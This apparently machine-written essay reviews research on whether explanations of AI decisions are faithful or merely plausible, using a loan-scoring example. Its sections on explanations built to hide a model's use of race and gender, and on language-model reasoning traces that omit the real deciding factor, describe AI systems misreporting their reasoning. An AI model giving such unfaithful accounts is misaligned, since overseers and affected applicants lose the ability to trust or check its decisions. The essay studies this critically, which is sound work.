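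Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn researchers not to confuse an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness to the model. They describe a program that learns to write explanations from examples written by people. Its explanations may sound right, but nothing guarantees that they match what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for a judge to rely on when considering a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

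"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) concludes that researchers should not ask people whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so people's judgements measure only how plausible the explanation seems.

In the loan example, suppose a second bank still uses the formula without the postcode. It sends its refused applicant the same sentence about two missed payments, but at this bank a clean record would have led to approval. Applicants at the two banks read identical words, so their satisfaction ratings should differ only by chance. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite a similar finding by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw a language model's responses in isolation rated those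 with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

A researcher can distinguish the two banks with a prediction test, by asking readers what the bank would decide if the same applicant had missed no payments. Most would presumably say it would approve the loan, which is right for the second bank but wrong for the first. But the test has to include such a case, because if nearly all the test applicants live in other postcodes, the readers' predictions will be about equally accurate for both banks.

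Although people take part in this test, it avoids Jacovi and Goldberg's objection because the correct answers come from the model. They list forward simulation as one way to check whether an explanation leads to different decisions from the model's. Another check, erasure, needs no participants. A program removes whatever the explanation says was important and checks whether the output changes. Erasing the two missed payments leaves the refusal in place, so the bank's explanation fails. "Because of your postcode" would fail too, since the applicant would still score −1.3 in another postcode.

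An explanation can also improve users' decisions without accurately describing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the model worked.

### Herman's argument about evaluation by people

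Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, argues that human evaluation can gradually make explanations less faithful. In Herman's terms, a descriptive explanation is as faithful as its format allows (a decision tree with a limited number of levels, for instance), while a persuasive one gives up some of that faithfulness to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations.

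People trust and understand models better when the models match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation method can score better by fitting its explanations more closely to the expectations and less closely to the model. Researchers publish the methods that score best, and others imitate them, perhaps without knowing why they scored well. Suppose most loan applicants believe that banks consider payment records but not addresses. A method that never mentions postcodes could get higher ratings than one that mentions them whenever they affect the decision, and researchers would copy it in later methods.

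Herman points out that machine translation also relies on human evaluation, but its researchers can tolerate human bias better because they aim to match human performance, whereas an explanation has to match the system.

The paper gives reasons for expecting this drift but no data on whether it has happened. Its premise about expectations is also open to doubt, because in Zemla and colleagues' forum study, agreement with what readers already knew made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for coherence. The argument also applies more to ratings than to prediction tests, because a method that left out the postcode would lose points on any test that included cases where the postcode affected the decision.

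### Data scientists and superficial stories

People with technical training can still be misled by plausible stories. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes how 11 data scientists at a large technology company examined a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Each had a tool that charted how much the features contributed to the predictions. The researchers had altered the data and asked questions meant to reveal six common problems. For example, they had changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which produced a spike at that age.

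Only 4 of the 11 questioned the spike, and participants found an average of 2.5 of the 6 problems. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense.

The charts in this part of the study accurately showed that the model had learned to treat 38-year-olds differently, and participants found ways to make that seem reasonable. In a survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues also tested false charts. For about half of the participants, they rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

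People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the false explanations did not go entirely unnoticed. But they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and about as willing to deploy the model. One of them thought it made "actual sense" that a person with a college education, a full-time private-sector job, a civilian spouse and white skin would have a high income.

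Many participants could not read the charts well enough to notice a fault. Only 5.6% accurately described what the scores meant in charts of single predictions. Participants with more experience of machine learning thought the model was less ready to deploy, so some of the problem may be participants' lack of training.

### Explanations designed to mislead

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately produced misleading explanations. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. They then used a program to find simple rules that closely matched the model's predictions but left out race and gender and included features people would expect, such as previous time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were much more willing to trust the model when they saw these rules than when they saw the model itself.

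Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can match every one of a model's predictions and still mislead people about which features the model uses. This can happen when the features it mentions contain the same information as the ones it omits. Suppose that everyone in the penalised postcode, and nobody else, uses the bank's Station Road branch. The explanation "We subtract 1.5 points from customers of the Station Road branch" would then predict every decision about a real customer without mentioning where people live.

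Forward simulation on real applications would not detect this. The researcher would need an artificial case in which the applicant moves to another postcode but keeps the same branch. The model's score would rise by 1.5, while the explanation implies it would stay the same.

Explanations can also be convincing when the model is wrong. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image classifiers, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. Finding an explanation convincing is therefore a poor way to check a prediction. Those explanations may still be faithful, because an explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong prediction.

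### Longer explanations from language models

Language models can produce as much explanation as a user wants, and people tend to be more confident in an answer when its explanation is longer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were to be correct. For 179 of them, the researchers varied the explanations. Some were long (a median of 115 words for one model), some were short (34 words for the same model), and some only stated a level of confidence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

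People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident when they saw only the statement of confidence. To see whether the longer explanations helped, the researchers calculated how often people were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The average was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the statement alone, which is moderate evidence that length did not affect people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

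The models' internal probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers about 75 to 78% of the time, compared with 59 to 60% for people who read the models' default explanations. Steyvers and colleagues then reanalysed their data as if people had seen only explanations whose wording matched the model's internal probability, with "I am not sure" appearing only when that probability was low. People's estimates of whether the model was right became more accurate, although people did not answer more of the exam questions correctly.

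The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are all old now, but the effect of length depends as much on the readers as on the models. However, the experiment measured trust in answers, and a long explanation might still describe the model's computation accurately.

Newer studies also find that the form of a text affects trust. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* reports that perceived understanding and trust rose when text written by a language model was added to technical charts. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of AI responses in which one was objectively better. Many preferred the worse response when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on.

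### Whether stated reasoning shows what a model did

Many recent language models write out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. People often take the trace as a record of how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite warnings that the trace may not reflect the model's internal computations, and experiments in which models could answer correctly even when their traces were not meaningful. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of the traces. A summary can leave out more information.

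A bank that used a language model for loan decisions could test whether the model's stated reasoning omits a factor by giving it the same application twice with only the postcode changed. If the model approves one version and refuses the other, but its reasoning for the refusal mentions only missed payments, it has left out the feature that made the difference. An applicant who sees only their own refusal cannot discover this.

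Palod and colleagues studied how traces affect readers by giving high school graduates eight difficult problems each in mathematics, physics or chemistry, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could earn a bonus for judging them correctly. Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw a post-hoc explanation, written after the answer, that argued for it, and another saw arguments for and against it. The table's figures for wrong answers follow from the paper's other results.

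| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw full traces made as many correct judgements as those who saw arguments on both sides. The signal detection measure d′ (higher is better) comes to about 0.58 for traces and 0.54 for arguments on both sides, compared with 0.19 for the answer alone. The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help, but these figures do not support such a sharp distinction.

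The paper also says that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance. The clearest pattern is that traces and one-sided explanations made people accept more answers, mostly right ones in this experiment.

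Participants rated the traces and their summaries least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer. A designer who followed these ratings would replace the traces with explanations written afterwards, which may be even less connected to how the model worked.

### Truth as a necessary condition

Miller can reply that his standard already excludes false explanations, since he treats truth as necessary, though not sufficient, for a good explanation. Grice's maxim of quality also requires speakers to say what is true. By that standard, an explanation that cited a feature the model did not use would fail, however much people liked it.

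The postcode example is harder, because "you missed two payments" is true and the missed payments counted for more than anything else. But readers will infer that a clean record would have been enough, which is false. The truth requirement excludes the bank's explanation only if it covers such inferences as well as the words. A designer then needs psychological research to find out what readers infer, and access to the model to check whether those inferences are right.

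The reply is also hard to reconcile with Miller's suggestion that simplicity, generality and coherence could matter as much as likelihood. If truth is necessary, a designer cannot sacrifice it to make an explanation simpler, more general or more coherent. Requiring truth also has no effect on an evaluation that measures only how satisfied people are.

### Faithful explanations that people cannot use

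It is not enough for an explanation to accurately describe the system either, because an applicant could do nothing with the millions of numbers in a neural network. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that sends a rejected applicant a list of the 100 most important features, when an extra $200 of income would have led to approval.

One way to avoid this problem is to use models that people can read directly, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends. The loan formula is such a model, and the bank could publish it, including its use of postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that researchers must still test claims that a model is interpretable by design. Some had made this claim about attention mechanisms, which give different weights to different parts of an input, but later work cast doubt on how faithfully those weights explain a model's decisions.

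People can also misunderstand a faithful explanation, and research on everyday explanation can help predict how. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) uses Malle's work to list what people look for when they explain behaviour: how the system represented the situation, what caused that representation, and what would have happened in a contrasting case. Some causes affect the outcome without affecting the representation. For example, a self-driving car reads a 20 km/h sign as 50 because debris covers its camera, then hits a bump and crashes. The bump contributed to the crash but didn't change what the car represented.

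Readers tend to guess whatever an explanation leaves out. Suppose an image classifier labels a cat a carnivore, and an explanation correctly reports that the classifier detected whiskers. Readers will assume that it detected the cat's whiskers, but it may have mistaken blades of grass for them. If so, they will be surprised when it labels another animal in long grass a carnivore. In the loan example, "your postcode lowered your score" is faithful, but readers may assume that the model considered local house prices or crime, and may wonder whether moving one street away would help. The bank can address both by saying that the penalty is a fixed number of points and applies only in that postcode.

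Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if the reader's picture of the system doesn't conflict with what the system does in other cases. They call faithfulness useful but not necessary for this. They point out that people accept explanations from each other without any guarantee of correctness. When a conflict appears, the reader can ask again and revise the picture.

By this standard, the bank's explanation fails when the applicant reapplies with a clean record and is refused again, but the applicant may have waited a year to find that out. Jacovi and colleagues say that people should search for conflicts until the search is "sufficient enough", and leave society or regulators to decide how much searching that requires. An applicant who sees one decision a year can hardly search at all, so someone with access to the model would have to do it for them. In practice, that search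 would be much like a prediction test.

### Faithfulness first, then human criteria

Several of these arguments point towards a two-part standard. Researchers would first check explanations against the system, then use findings about people to choose among those that passed. In 2017, Herman proposed an early version that separates describing a model from adapting the description to its users. Only the second task would need experiments with people, so the first would cost less.

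For the refused applicant, the first part would give results like these:

| Explanation | Result of the check | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "With no missed payments, we would have approved you" | False: the score would be −1.2 | |
| "With an income of 96,000, we would have approved you" | True: the score would be 0 | The missed payments and the postcode |
| "With no missed payments and an address in another postcode, we would have approved you" | True: the score would be 0.3 | The effects of income and years in the job |
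| The whole formula | True | Nothing |

Someone who prefers simple explanations would then choose the income of 96,000, because it requires only one change. That explanation is contrastive and true, but it conceals the postcode. Martens and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a bank tells a woman that she could get a loan with a higher income, a longer job history and a smaller loan, but deliberately does not tell her that it would have approved her if she were a man. Both explanations would pass the first check, so checking whether each statement is true cannot prevent this kind of concealment.

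Any explanation short enough to use has to leave something out, so the standard also needs a rule about omissions. It could permit an omission if readers can still correctly predict the cases that matter for their purpose. The explanation about income would then pass for an applicant who only wants to know what salary to aim for, but not for one who wants to know whether the bank penalises their neighbourhood. The bank would therefore have to know the applicant's purpose before choosing an explanation, or always disclose certain features, such as postcode or gender.

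The first part is also harder to apply to complicated models, where the answer is not a simple yes or no. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model and must lose information, so it will be wrong for some inputs. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, perhaps for particular tasks or groups of similar inputs. They do not say how to define an explanation that is faithful enough to be useful.

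Once faithfulness is a matter of degree, the two parts are no longer separate. Herman's example is a decision tree with 40 levels that imitates a model as closely as possible. A designer who cuts it to 10 levels makes it readable but less accurate, and user ratings might favour cutting it further. Requiring a minimum level of faithfulness would limit the damage, but an average can hide errors that fall on a small group. If 2% of applicants live in the penalised postcode, an explanation that ignores the postcode will agree with the model in at least 98% of cases, and all of its errors will concern people who live there.
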